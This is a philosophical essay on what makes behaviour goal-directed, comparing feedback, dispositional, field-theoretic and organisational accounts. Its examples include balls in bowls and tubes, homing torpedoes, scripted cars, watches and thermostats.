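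Nagel tried to avoid the problem by distinguishing the laws of nature from the structure of a particular system. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. No law of nature links the spread to the speed, so the link comes from how people built the engine.

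Bedau answers that the same holds for the ball. If the bowl is smashed, the ball no longer gets a push back that matches its displacement, so that match also came from a structure. Different bowls would produce different forces at the same displacement. In a steeper bowl the force could be 0.2 newtons at 5 centimetres, and on an upturned bowl it would point outwards. This variety meets the possible objection that on a flat table the push back is zero everywhere, whereas the disconnected governor's arms can still take many positions.

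A better reply goes back to Nagel's phrase "at a given moment" and takes "possible" to mean possible for the system as it stands. Just after a sudden change in the weather, the heating can be adding 15 degrees while it is 10 degrees outside, with no change to the wiring. The force on the ball at a given displacement cannot change unless the bowl does. This restores the contrast, but makes it depend heavily on the delay between disturbance and response. A thermostat that reacted instantly would be no different from the bowl in this respect. No real thermostat is that fast, but it would be odd if making one faster gradually deprived it of its goal.

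The choice of description matters even when every law is known. Lenia is a computer simulation in which a single rule updates every cell of a grid from the values of the cells around it. Some arrangements form stable moving patterns, which researchers call creatures. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) placed four kinds of creature in ten environments containing regions from which no information reached the cells. They started each kind in the middle, facing each of 360 directions, and ran each simulation for 2,000 steps. Three kinds tended to turn away from these regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died on contact with them.

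The creatures seem to have some independence between disturbance and response, although their cells have none, since the rule permits only one next grid. The same pattern can travel in any direction regardless of where the blind region lies, including into that region, which can destroy it. When Cool and colleagues blocked a small patch on a creature's right side, it generally turned left, and when they blocked a patch on its left side, it turned right. They describe the creatures as using their freedom to change direction in order to preserve their shape.

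However, a ball that bounces off a wall also turns away from it, and we don't say that the ball avoids walls. Creatures in Lenia made large turns only after long recoveries in which they had become badly distorted, so the turns seem to be at least partly a by-product of damage. To apply the independence condition, we would need to know whether the same creature, meeting the same obstacle from the same position, could have turned the other way. Under Lenia's rule, it couldn't have. But the answer might change if we ignore some details of the cells, so that several slightly different states count as the same encounter. Whether a response is independent therefore depends on how the system is described, and any claim of independence should specify that description.

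### Impossible goals and repeated failures

The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984, as Lee and McShea summarise, that Nagel's account cannot count someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine as goal-directed. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust itself until it found a combination of variables that achieved the goal, and no combination produces a perpetual motion machine. Sommerhoff's definition has the same problem, since a table of circumstances and responses would contain no successes, and therefore no right pairs to distinguish from wrong ones.

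Ordinary failure is easier to handle. If the heating can add at most 15 degrees and it is minus 10 outside, the room reaches only 5. The thermostat is still directed at 20, because on a milder morning the heating would have brought the room there. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) thinks that theories that try to reduce goals to behaviour have their best chance if they appeal to what would have happened in this way. Sommerhoff's definition already does this, since it covers values that the variables did not actually take.

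But what an animal would have done is not always a reliable guide to its goal. Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. The fact that it would have chased a mouse doesn't show that it is after one, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there for cream. Tugby adds the opposite case, in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would not have chased one, because its owner would have offered it salmon the moment the mouse appeared.

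Woodfield suggested on Braithwaite's behalf that the behaviour need reach the goal only if there are no obstacles. Tugby points out that this requires a definition of an obstacle. No list could cover every possible one. If an obstacle is anything that stops the goal from being reached, the definition means only that the cat would succeed unless something made it fail, which is true of everything.

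Ehring's bird of prey, which systematically misses slightly and so wounds its victims without killing them, presents a further problem. Its dives fit the movements of its prey as closely as the heating fits the weather, but they reliably produce a wound. Someone applying the independence condition would correctly conclude that the bird has a goal, but would wrongly take that goal to be wounding. An observer could learn more from what the bird does next. If it keeps attacking a wounded pigeon and stops when the pigeon is dead, that is evidence that it wanted to kill. There is no such evidence if it always loses interest after the first strike.

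Woodfield's account avoids the problem of impossible goals by starting from desire. In the central cases, a system has a goal because it wants something, and people can want the impossible. He extended the idea to systems with inner states that sufficiently resemble wanting. According to Okasha, Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire to become a frog. This is a strong objection to Woodfield's account as a general theory, but it does not explain how the inventor of the perpetual motion machine can have an impossible goal.

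Tugby concludes, more radically, that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains how a system would behave in various circumstances and can't be reduced to that behaviour. The cat could then be after a mouse even though the salmon would have distracted it. But an investigator would still run the same experiments, since the only way to detect such a property is to see what the system does when circumstances change.

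### Where the system ends

The independence condition also assumes that we know what the system is. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that observers decide this, and that goals appear or disappear depending on their choice. In her account, behaviour is goal-directed when many starting states lead to a few final ones, so that the starting state can no longer be inferred from the final one. She equates this with a fall in entropy, roughly the number of arrangements a system might be in. Since the basic laws of physics preserve information, the details of the starting state must have gone outside the system.

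Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who guards a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all of them are on the left. With ten molecules, each of which could have started on either side, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible starting arrangements and one final arrangement. The demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecules were. If we count only the gas as the system, its entropy has fallen, and she says we may describe the gas as wanting to shrink. If we include the demon and its memory, the total entropy has not changed, and there is no longer a goal.

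By this standard the ball has a goal too, if we draw the system's boundary tightly enough to exclude the bowl and the air. The ball ends at the bottom wherever it started, and friction carries the traces of its starting point into them as heat. Samengo accepts that almost any local fall in entropy lets an observer ascribe a goal, but adds that observers do so only when it helps them to predict. If the demon acts only some of the time, the theory that the gas has the goal of shrinking will fail the rest of the time, and a better theory has to mention the demon.

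Directive correlation gives the opposite result about where to draw the system's boundary. The match that needs explaining is between the side from which a molecule approaches and the position of the door. The demon could make the mistake of opening the door to a molecule on the left, which would let it escape, or of closing it to a molecule on the right, which would keep it from joining the others. It avoids both. The goal appears only when the system includes the demon as well as the gas, which is when it disappears under Samengo's entropy test.

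A heated room behaves the same way. An observer can leave out the boiler and thermostat and describe the room only as a space that stays at 20 degrees, but that choice does not affect whether the heating would have changed if the weather had.

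## The ball in the funnel and the ball in the tube

Philosophers who refuse to call the ball in a bowl goal-directed usually require something more inside the system, such as a programme or parts that can vary independently. In 2012 Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, proposed looking outside the system. He and Babcock have since developed this idea into what they call field theory. They grant the ball a very small degree of goal-directedness, but they care more about the contrast between things that can stray from whatever guides them and things that can't.

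### Fields and what they contain

In this theory, a field is a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can influence it at any point inside. The food gradient around a bacterium is a field, and so is the noise that spreads out from a torpedo's target. Babcock and McShea mean the word literally but apply it broadly. An advertising campaign counts because billboards and screens are physical objects that act on the customers among them. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that mosquitoes can form a field too. In the Alaskan Arctic, the summer mosquito population weighs roughly 96 million pounds (about 44,000 tonnes) and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The population as a whole guides a herd, though no single mosquito does. It surrounds the caribou and is thinner in some directions than in others, and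 they head for the thinner parts.

Upper direction is the influence of a field on the things within it. "Upper" refers to size, not height. Lateral direction is the influence of things of about the same size on each other, as when one billiard ball hits another. McShea illustrates the difference on his Duke University research page, *Teleology*, with a helium balloon that hangs still in a room. If he moves the balloon 3 centimetres to the left, any one atom inside may be moving right at that moment because it is bouncing off its neighbours. Over a longer time, its average position shifts 3 centimetres to the left. McShea attributes the average shift to upper direction and calls the rest of the atom's movement free.

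McShea and Babcock explain plasticity and persistence by the field's extent. Because a field covers a wide area, it can guide a thing from many starting points (plasticity) and guide it back after it is knocked off course (persistence). No future event has to cause the present behaviour, since the field is already present wherever the thing wanders.

Their more contentious claim, which they call external direction, is that guidance always comes from the field and never from the thing it guides. A bacterium needs sensors and a flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives it, but nothing inside it contains information about where the food is. "External" means outside the guided thing, which need not be a whole organism. Thyroid hormone circulates through an animal's body and directs its heart and liver, so the hormone field is outside the heart but inside the animal.

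The claim seems too strong. Suppose a mutation reversed the bacterium's response, so that its straight runs lasted longer when the concentration was falling. It would then swim away from the food in the same gradient. The gradient supplies the information about where the food is, but the bacterium's own machinery determines whether it approaches or retreats. Although Babcock and McShea accept that internal mechanisms are crucial, the field alone can't make one end of the gradient the goal.

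### Three sources of freedom

For Babcock and McShea, freedom is movement independent of the field. It is always relative to a particular field, just as a released convict is free of the prison while many other things still constrain him. It is also possible even if the laws of physics determine every movement. If a grain of sand turns a bacterium round, those laws may fix every detail of the collision, but the turn is free with respect to the food gradient because the gradient did not cause it.

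Babcock and McShea distinguish three kinds of freedom by where the independent movement comes from. Lateral freedom comes from contact with something of about the same size, such as the grain of sand, or a piece of kelp that snags a torpedo. A bus passenger knocked sideways by another passenger has lateral freedom with respect to the bus, although, as they admit, he did not freely choose to move. Field-overlap freedom comes from a second field. If the wind blows a beach ball up a river, the ball is partly free of the current because the wind is directing it.

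Autonomous freedom comes from inside the thing that moves, as in the bacterium's runs and tumbles. The gradient affects only how long the runs last. The molecular machinery that drives the flagellum produces the tumbling and the starting direction of each run, which would be the same in any gradient. Babcock and McShea also see this freedom in a shopper who ignores an advertisement, and in a tick that has climbed onto an animal and could bite its neck or its belly. If warmth and smell attract the tick equally to both, something in its own nervous system sends it one way or the other.

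On this account, the bacterium's free movements include those that take it away from the food, while the adjustment that brings it closer on average is not free. In other cases the free movement is skilful, as when a self-driving car following a route from satellite signals swerves to avoid a pothole. The swerve is free with respect to the satellite guidance. Babcock and McShea remark that freedom at one level looks like noise from the level above. Since blunders and skilful manoeuvres both count as free, freedom can be a sign of goal-directedness only if a field is also exerting some influence.

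McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistent and plastic behaviour arises at intermediate levels of freedom and upper direction. A thing must be free enough to stray, since otherwise it would have nothing to return from, but a field must also control it enough to bring it back.

McShea calls the balance between the two delicate, which seems wrong. The bacterium and the torpedo are both standard examples of goal-directed systems, yet the bacterium goes the wrong way in nearly half its moves, while a good torpedo hardly strays. The intermediate range therefore includes nearly everything between the two extremes. Goal-directedness also can't be greatest in the middle of that range, because then engineers who improved a torpedo's steering would make it less goal-directed.

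### From the funnel to the tube

Babcock and McShea apply the theory to a ball that rolls down a funnel. The ball arrives at the bottom wherever it starts and whatever knocks it on the way. It has no autonomous freedom, because nothing inside it could drive it against gravity, but it has plenty of lateral freedom, because irregularities in the surface keep deflecting it. They conclude that the ball is goal-directed to some degree.

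Babcock and McShea then replace the funnel with a tube very slightly wider than the ball. As the ball's capacity to deviate approaches zero, they say, it "ceases to be teleological". Both balls reach the bottom every time, so reliability cannot explain the difference. They concede that it is odd to call a ball in a funnel teleological, but they think their theory respects the intuition that it has at least a trace of goal-directedness that the ball in the tube lacks. For similar reasons, they don't count a car that follows a fixed script of turns as goal-directed.

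The field in these examples is not obvious. Gravity is one, but Babcock and McShea also allow solid fields, such as the sloping bank of a lake, which directs rain back into the water. By that standard the tube is a field too, because it encloses the ball and acts on it all the way down. Yet a bump in the funnel is also solid and pushes on the ball, and they count its push as a source of freedom. The theory can explain the difference by size. The bump is no bigger than the ball, so its push is lateral, while the tube is much bigger, so its push is upper direction. But there would be no sharp line between a rough funnel and one with a winding surface.

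### Correction and prevention

A tube can keep a ball near the middle without ever returning it there. Suppose a heavy ball runs down a long, gently sloping gutter with a rounded bottom. When the ball is a distance x to one side, its weight pushes it back towards the middle with a force

F = kx

where k, the stiffness, is 200 newtons per metre. (A ball of about 2 kilograms would behave like this if its centre moved on an arc with a radius of 10 centimetres.) A steady side wind of 2 newtons pushes the ball outwards until the restoring force is also 2 newtons, which happens at x = 2/200 = 0.01 metres.

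A second ball runs down a square tube with a smooth, flat floor and one centimetre of clearance on each side. Nothing pushes this ball towards the middle, so the same wind drives it sideways until it meets the wall. Once both balls have settled, each travels to the end exactly one centimetre off the centre line. Someone who saw only the two traces could not tell which ball was being pulled back towards the centre and which was stopped by a wall.

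Changing the wind separates them.

| Side wind, starting from 2 newtons | Ball in the gutter settles at | Ball in the square tube settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 newtons | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Falls to 1 newton | 0.005 m | 0.01 m |
| Rises to 4 newtons | 0.02 m | 0.01 m |
| Stops | the middle | 0.01 m |

The gutter pushes the ball back towards the middle with a force that depends on how far the ball has strayed, and it keeps pushing until the ball gets there. This is correction, at least in the thin sense that the deviation produces the force that reduces it. The wall of the tube exerts no force until the ball has moved a centimetre, and then it resists any force it can withstand. It prevents further deviation but doesn't undo what has already happened. In the strongest wind, prevention keeps the ball closer to the centre line than correction does. A straight track is therefore poor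 evidence of correction, and the better test is to let the wind drop and see whether the ball returns to the middle.

Another test is to remove the wall. The ball in the square tube then drifts away for good. This comparison may seem unfair, because a ball in a gutter would drift away too if somebody flattened the gutter. A fairer version puts upright walls inside the gutter, with 0.01 metres of clearance, and removes only those. In a wind of 2 newtons the ball just touches the wall without pressing on it, and removing the wall changes nothing. In a wind of 4 newtons the curve supplies 2 newtons of the push back and the wall supplies the other 2. Without the wall the ball moves out to 0.02 metres and stops there. Removing the wall thus shows how much of the push back it supplied, and in the square tube it supplied all of it.

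The boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp. A real wall gives a little and pushes back harder the more it gives, so it is a very stiff spring. If the gutter's stiffness were 200,000 newtons per metre, a wind pushing with a force of 2 newtons would move the ball a hundredth of a millimetre, and the ball would look unable to stray. This fits a theory on which goal-directedness comes in degrees.

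It is less clear that the ball corrects anything. Tugby defines a persistent system as one that makes compensatory changes when something disturbs it. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes. A torpedo compensates by moving its rudder. The ball in the gutter doesn't change itself, and its weight and the slope beneath it supply the push. On this definition the ball is not persistent, although the ball and gutter together may be. McShea and Babcock would not object, since they think guidance always comes from outside, but they do attribute the persistence to the ball.

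### A ball that somebody lifts

The tube creates a difficulty for Babcock and McShea if it stands upright. Suppose somebody uses a magnet to lift a steel ball 30 centimetres up the tube and then lets go. The ball falls back, as it would from any other height. It cannot move sideways, but it has moved away from the bottom and returned.

Lee and McShea's measure of persistence even gives this ball a perfect score, if gravity is treated as equivalent to the bacterium's food gradient. Something moving at random in the tube would go down half the time, so R is one half. After its release the ball goes down every time, so persistence is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1. The carriage on its ratchet received no score because it could not go backwards.

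One could reply that the lift is not a deviation, because the tube contains only one course to the bottom and the magnet has just moved the ball back along it. But that reasoning would also disqualify the ball in the funnel, because every point on the funnel's surface lies on some course to the bottom and a nudge only moves the ball from one such course to another. Babcock quotes a definition from McShea's 2012 paper that requires a return to "that same trajectory", but this would not help either, because a ball that hits a bump in a funnel usually reaches the bottom by a new path.

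A second reply is that only some disturbances count. Nobody expects a torpedo to recover from a direct hit, and Tugby's definition of persistence likewise covers only disturbances within a certain range. For a descending ball, perhaps only sideways bumps count, since nothing normally lifts it. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that the ball in the tube lacks persistence only with respect to sideways bumps, and someone interested in lifts would conclude that the same ball is persistent.

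The best reply is to accept that the ball in the upright tube is slightly goal-directed. Its field is gravity, and the magnet moves it independently of gravity, so it has lateral freedom up and down and almost none sideways. Babcock already grants a very low degree of teleology to a falling rock, which doesn't correct sideways knocks either, so it would be strange to deny the ball the same. To remove all freedom, the tube would need a ratchet that stops the ball from going back up. The ratcheted carriage therefore illustrates Babcock and McShea's claim better than their own tube.

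### The torpedo that never strays

Babcock and McShea say that a homing torpedo which heads straight for its target "is not free", and that goal-directedness requires freedom. Together these statements seem to imply that a torpedo isn't goal-directed on a run when nothing disturbs it. McShea suggests the same on the Duke University page, where he writes that without occasional errors there would be no persistence.

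If actual deviations were necessary, two identical torpedoes could differ in goal-directedness because kelp had knocked one of them off course. The other would lack a goal until something knocked it off course too, even though its microphones and rudder were working. This is hard to believe, and other passages suggest a better view. Babcock and McShea describe the ball in the tube as losing its capacity for deviation, and they call an employee free with respect to an employer's demand because she could do something else. Babcock ties something's degree of teleology to its capacity to deviate from its trajectory and return. On this reading, "not free" describes an uneventful run, while goal-directedness depends on what the torpedo would do on other runs. McShea's remark about errors is then true of persistence in action and of our evidence for it.

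Philosophers call a capacity of this kind a disposition. Fragility is another disposition, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. The obvious way to define a disposition is by a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. For example, the torpedo is persistent if it would turn back towards the ship after something knocked it off course. Tugby shows that such definitions face the same problem for goals as for fragility.

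He takes one kind of problem from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who described a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the moment anything touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, but no current would flow on contact. Martin called the device a fink. A torpedo would have a fink if any jolt also disabled its steering. In 1981 the philosopher Lowell Nissen had described similar cases for goals, including a person who sincerely wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. This person has a goal but very little persistence, which counts against defining goal-directedness by persistence. Babcock and McShea avoid that definition.

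David Lewis tried to repair the counterfactual definition by holding fixed, for long enough, the internal properties that produce the behaviour. The torpedo would then be persistent if it would turn back as long as its steering stayed intact. But something outside the system can also interfere. Although a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, boron rods can act as what philosophers call an antidote, stopping the reaction by absorbing radiation without changing the uranium's own properties.

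A tube can act as an antidote, preventing an ability from being exercised without removing it. If a straight, close-fitting tube ran from a torpedo to a ship, with walls that let sound through, the torpedo could not stray, but its steering would be unchanged. If the tube broke and a current pushed the torpedo aside, it would turn back towards the ship's noise. The ball in the square tube has no such hidden ability, so if its tube broke, the wind would carry it off.

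This is a problem for a test based on the capacity to deviate, because such a test groups the torpedo with the ball. Babcock and McShea could answer that the torpedo keeps some autonomous freedom, just as they say that a prisoner chained to a wall can still think what he likes. That answer seems right, but it relies on what the torpedo's own parts can do. Goal-directedness requires the capacity to correct. The capacity to deviate matters because a system that cannot deviate never uses its capacity to correct, so nobody can observe that capacity.

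The opposite error is to credit an object with a disposition it lacks. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes an irritating noise when struck, so somebody nearby always tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Philosophers call this mimicry. Similarly, if a bystander returned the ball to the middle of the square tube after every gust, the ball would mimic persistence, because the bystander would be correcting its position. Field theory can handle this case, since the bystander pushes the ball from one place at a time and does not surround it. The ball isn't goal-directed, though the larger system of ball and bystander may be.

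These cases show that a single "if" sentence rarely captures a capacity, but they don't show that capacities are unreal. Tugby mentions a more flexible proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. This would suit the bacterium, which recovers from many knocks but not all. We would still have to specify which cases to include and what proportion is suitable, and Tugby reports that critics see a risk of triviality here too.

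If goal-directedness is instead a real property, as Tugby suggests, it might be a power, meaning a disposition that explains such counterfactuals rather than consisting in them. Complex systems would have this power, and it would work from many starting points and despite obstacles. A power can exist without ever producing its effect, so the torpedo on a calm day and a hunter that always fails can both still be goal-directed. Tugby admits that impossible goals remain a difficulty.

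### Does the theory admit too much?

The class of goal-directed systems becomes very large if it includes balls in bowls and, to a slight degree, falling rocks. McShea and Babcock also include hurricanes, which generate their own eye and eye wall and restore themselves after disturbances as long as warm, moist air keeps rising. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) argues that most proposed causes of evolutionary trends also imply goal-directedness, though he does not think every trend is goal-directed.

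Babcock and McShea answer that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which scientists use without complaint. The comparison isn't reassuring, because nobody expects the word "mechanism" to separate a bacterium from a rock, whereas "goal-directed" was supposed to mark some such difference. Their better point is that being inside a field is not sufficient for goal-directedness. Most things in the Milky Way are not guided by it, but dung beetles use it as a reference to roll their dung away in a straight line, and they become disoriented when researchers block their view of the sky.

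McShea also declines to call the helium atom in the balloon teleological, but his theory gives little reason to exclude it. The atom is inside a larger structure that directs it on average, and it wanders under local influences. If we take its end to be staying near the centre of the balloon, it repeatedly returns there, though nothing draws it to the centre in particular. To exclude the atom, McShea would have to require that the field respond in some way to the atom's deviations, which would bring his theory much closer to the feedback accounts.

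Babcock suspects that people exclude the ball in the bowl because gravity is familiar. He imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes seek food. Microbes would then seem more like falling rocks, but they would be as goal-directed as before because their behaviour would not have changed. Nagel conceded that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. Babcock is right that explaining behaviour doesn't make it any less goal-directed. But the ball also fails the independence condition, as it did before Newton.

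The main defence is that the ball is goal-directed only to a minimal degree. McShea and Babcock measure the degree by the number of nested levels of structure and the number of such hierarchies running in parallel. The ball has one level, a solid object within a gravitational field. A dung beetle has nested nervous and motor systems for keeping to a straight line, and others for steering round obstacles, following smells and regulating its body.

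A ball in a smooth bowl comes back after every nudge, so persistence alone would rank it far above the bacterium. Counting levels reverses the order, but that criterion needs a justification, because a system can be very complicated without having a goal.

One way to judge how goal-directed a system is would be by the range of disturbances from which it recovers. A ball that rolls into a small dent halfway down a funnel stays there, although gravity is pulling on it as before. A beetle that meets a stone can walk round it and resume its course, because it has separate systems for avoiding obstacles and for keeping direction. Extra levels and parallel systems would then matter when they let a system cope with more kinds of disturbance, and additional organs that didn't help in this way would not make a beetle more goal-directed.

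## Clocks, scripted cars and thermostats

A mechanical watch can have more than a hundred parts, and it keeps time far more reliably than a bacterium finds food. Yet few people would say that the watch is trying to show the right time. McShea and Babcock say this is because it cannot correct its own errors. If the mechanism falters, the watch runs slow or fast until somebody resets it, whereas a modern watch that receives a Bluetooth signal from a phone corrects itself.

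Suppose each watch loses five seconds a day. After thirty days the mechanical watch is two and a half minutes slow, and nothing inside it responds to the loss. If the other watch syncs with the phone once a day, it is never more than about five seconds slow.

The mechanical watch does recover from some disturbances. A knock can make its balance wheel swing too widely or too narrowly, but the swing soon returns to its usual width, because the energy from the mainspring exactly makes up for friction only at that width. The watch is therefore persistent with respect to the swing of its wheel, but not with respect to the time on its dial, because it never makes up the seconds lost in the meantime.

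If its owner reset it every morning, the mechanical watch would only mimic persistence, like the ball that a bystander kept returning to the middle of its tube. The modern watch has its own receiver and a circuit that changes the display. McShea and Babcock attribute its persistence mostly to the signal, which surrounds the watch and reaches it wherever its owner goes. Being surrounded seems less important than they suggest, because a station clock that gets its corrections from a master clock through a single wire will keep time just as well as long as nobody moves it.

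The signal also determines the watch's goal, if it has one. If the phone switches to the wrong time zone, the watch does too, so that goal would be to match the phone. An animal's daily bodily rhythms have something in common with both watches. Sunlight regulates these rhythms, as Babcock and McShea note, but they can continue without it for a while.

### Parts that push one another

In 2012 McShea suggested a general reason why machines seem to lack goals. Larger structures, such as hormone fields, direct most of an organism's parts to some degree, whereas each part of a machine mostly pushes the next. He was tempted to say that this difference makes organisms rich in teleology and machines poor in it.

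The Watt governor is a counterexample. Its arms move a linkage, which moves a valve, so each part acts on the next, as in a watch, yet the governor corrects the engine's speed. McShea could reply that the engine is larger than the valve and so directs it from above. But a watch's movement is also larger than its hands, and it directs them without correcting them. Unlike the governor, a mechanical watch has no path by which an error on the dial could affect the parts that drive the hands.

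### The car with a million journeys

Babcock and McShea imagine a self-driving car with no satellite guidance or sensors. Its programmers have specified all the steering and braking for driving from any of a thousand starting points to any of a thousand destinations, up to a million journeys in all. The car does not reach its destination if it starts anywhere else, and it does not steer back if a pothole knocks it to one side. A pothole that turned it by two degrees would put it about 3.5 metres off its line after 100 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

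A car with satellite guidance and sensors can cope with both problems. Babcock and McShea stress that algorithms fix every swerve of this car too, so both cars may be completely deterministic. The difference is that the guided car's movements depend on where it is and what is in front of it.

They conclude a little too quickly that the scripted car is incapable of plasticity. Braithwaite required only that behaviour reach its goal in more than one set of circumstances, and the car can reach each destination from a thousand places, so by his standard it is very plastic. That seems to be a fault in the standard, because the programmers had to foresee every starting point and would have to write new scripts to add another.

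The scripted car is also a problem for Mayr, who counted the programmed activities of machines as goal-directed. The car only follows its programme, so it should be one of his best examples. The guided car depends much more on information that nobody could have programmed in beforehand.

### Scripts and observation tables

A script gives an action for each moment, such as turning the wheel five degrees left after twelve seconds. An observation table gives an action for each possible sensor reading, such as steering right when the car is left of centre. Programmers could write either in advance, so the scripted car's failing can't simply be that somebody fixed all its actions beforehand.

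Suppose a car has to be in the middle of its lane at the end of each of ten steps. During each step the road pushes it one unit left, one unit right or not at all. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of pushes. A script that cancels one sequence fails on every other, so the programmers would need 59,049 scripts. They would also have to know which sequence was coming to choose the right script.

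A car that measures its distance x from the middle needs only the rule "move by −x". As a table, the rule has three entries, one for each position where a push can leave the car. Programmers could also write a much longer table, with an entry for every history of pushes up to the current step.

| Number of steps | Scripts needed, one for each sequence | Entries in a table of histories | Entries in a table of current positions |
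|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,572 | 3 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 5.2 billion | 3 |

If error-correction is enough for goal-directedness, a car that looks up each move in a complete table is goal-directed. The table gives the same output as the rule for every input, so a car using either would recover from the same pushes, and each correction would occur because of a deviation. The match between push and response also needs explaining, as the independence condition requires, because the programmers could have filled in a wrong entry and the car would then have left its lane. A car using the table of histories would also be goal-directed, although that table would be extremely wasteful.

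The contrast between scripts and tables depends on what the observations are about. A clock reading is an observation, so a script is a table whose only input is the time. A table whose only input was the colour of the sky would be no better at correcting errors, because the input has to vary with the deviation or with whatever is about to cause it. If somebody covered the sensors, the scripted car would drive as before, but the car with the table would soon drift out of its lane.

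Babcock and McShea say that teleology without a guiding field is conceivable but, in engineering terms, "pretty much impossible". The number of scripts supports them, especially since a real road can disturb a car in far more than three ways. A car that followed a kerb by touching it with a metal whisker is a harder case for them, because it would correct its course through contact alone and would be easy to build. They could call the kerb a field, since they allow solid ones, but then they would be claiming little more than that a car must get information about its position from outside.

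In 2012, McShea considered courtship displays in which each animal seems to have a ready response to anything its partner is likely to do, and no larger structure directs the pair. He left open whether the pair's joint behaviour could be persistent and plastic. He noted that such displays usually begin only under rather strict conditions, and that two things can regulate each other while the pair as a whole drifts, as two orbiting bodies do.

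### Targets that somebody else sets

A heating timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning follows a script. A thermostat has a control loop, so it can detect and correct errors, which the timer, the mechanical watch and the scripted car can't do. Many philosophers and biologists would still deny that the thermostat has a goal of its own, because somebody else chose the target temperature.

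As part of a theory of biological agency, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that a thermostat can correct deviations, but people outside it decide what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who argued in 2013 that the purpose of a hammer, a thermostat or an engine is external, because a designer or user assigns it. An organism's purpose is internal, because its parts help maintain the system that lets them keep working.

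The organisational account of goals, which Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich defended in 2017, develops this idea. Its central notion is closure, which means that an organism's structures, such as enzymes and membranes, channel the processes that produce and repair those structures. The organism still takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes and maintains the parts that use them. On this account, the goal of this activity is the organism's own continued existence. A thermostat has feedback but not closure, because heating the room does not repair its switch and a cold room usually does not damage it.

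López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a way to estimate how far a system maintains the parts that turn its measurements into actions. They call it the semantic closure index, and in simplified notation it is

SCI = Σ wᵢmᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a weight for how much the system's viability depends on part i. The value mᵢ is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the part, and fᵢ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between measurement and action. Both are otherwise 0. A thermostat's sensor and switch both have an f of 1 and an m of 0, so the index is 0 whatever the weights. An imaginary thermostat that could rebuild its sensor but not its equally important switch would score 0.5. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer the formula as a first approximation and warn that no single measure is enough. They also recommend interrupting one of the structures directly to see whether the system restores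 or replaces it. A thermostat fails this test because it cannot repair or replace a bent switch.

Whether a system has a goal can't be settled just by showing that somebody else set its target. A courier delivering a parcel has the goal of reaching the address, even though a customer chose it. No mammal chose to keep its body at 37 degrees. An organisational theorist therefore has to rely on closure, regardless of who set the target.

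Having something to lose is not enough to give a system a goal of its own either. Suppose a thermostat hangs in an Arctic hut, and its circuits will crack if the hut gets too cold. The thermostat protects itself by keeping the hut at 20 degrees, but it still can't make or repair any of its parts. If danger alone were enough, the thermostat would gain a goal when moved from Spain to the Arctic, without any change in how it works. Requiring closure avoids that odd result, but closure is a much more demanding condition, and no ordinary machine comes close to meeting it.

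### What failure means for a machine

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, build on the organisational account but make error central to it. They point out that if a goal were whatever state a system finally settles into, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the chief goal of every animal would be to die.

They argue instead that goal-directed behaviour depends on its goal from beginning to end. Somebody who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking towards it all along, because the walk did not begin with that goal. Once the behaviour is under way, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. It must move on to something else when it succeeds, and adjust its method, try a substitute or switch to another goal when it fails. One of their examples is a party guest who wants a ginger ale and looks in the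 fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café.

A thermostat meets only part of this description. It compensates for the weather, but if the boiler runs out of fuel, it keeps signalling for heat indefinitely. Barandiaran and Rama call such repetition blind and compare it to a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme.

A delivery robot could do much better by trying another street, then another door, and finally giving up and returning to its charger. Barandiaran and Rama would still object that the failure has no consequences for the robot, even if the delivery were recorded as failed. They think an agent's goals ultimately serve to maintain the web of habits that gives it its identity. This condition, rather than the list of behaviours, excludes the robot, and somebody who did not already accept the organisational account would have little reason to add the condition.

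Being prone to mistakes does not distinguish organisms from thermostats either. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, hold that goal-directed activity can always go well or badly, and that it needs no beliefs or desires. Their example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. A clot may form when it should not and block an artery, or fail to form when it should.

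A thermostat above a hot lamp also responds to a misleading sign, and turns off the heating in a cold room. But a misplaced clot can kill the animal, while the cold room matters only to the people in it. This is probably the best reason to say that the thermostat's goal is not its own. The thermostat can still have a goal, because its behaviour is organised towards a particular temperature. If somebody turns the dial from 20 degrees to 18, it will keep the room at 18 just as well.

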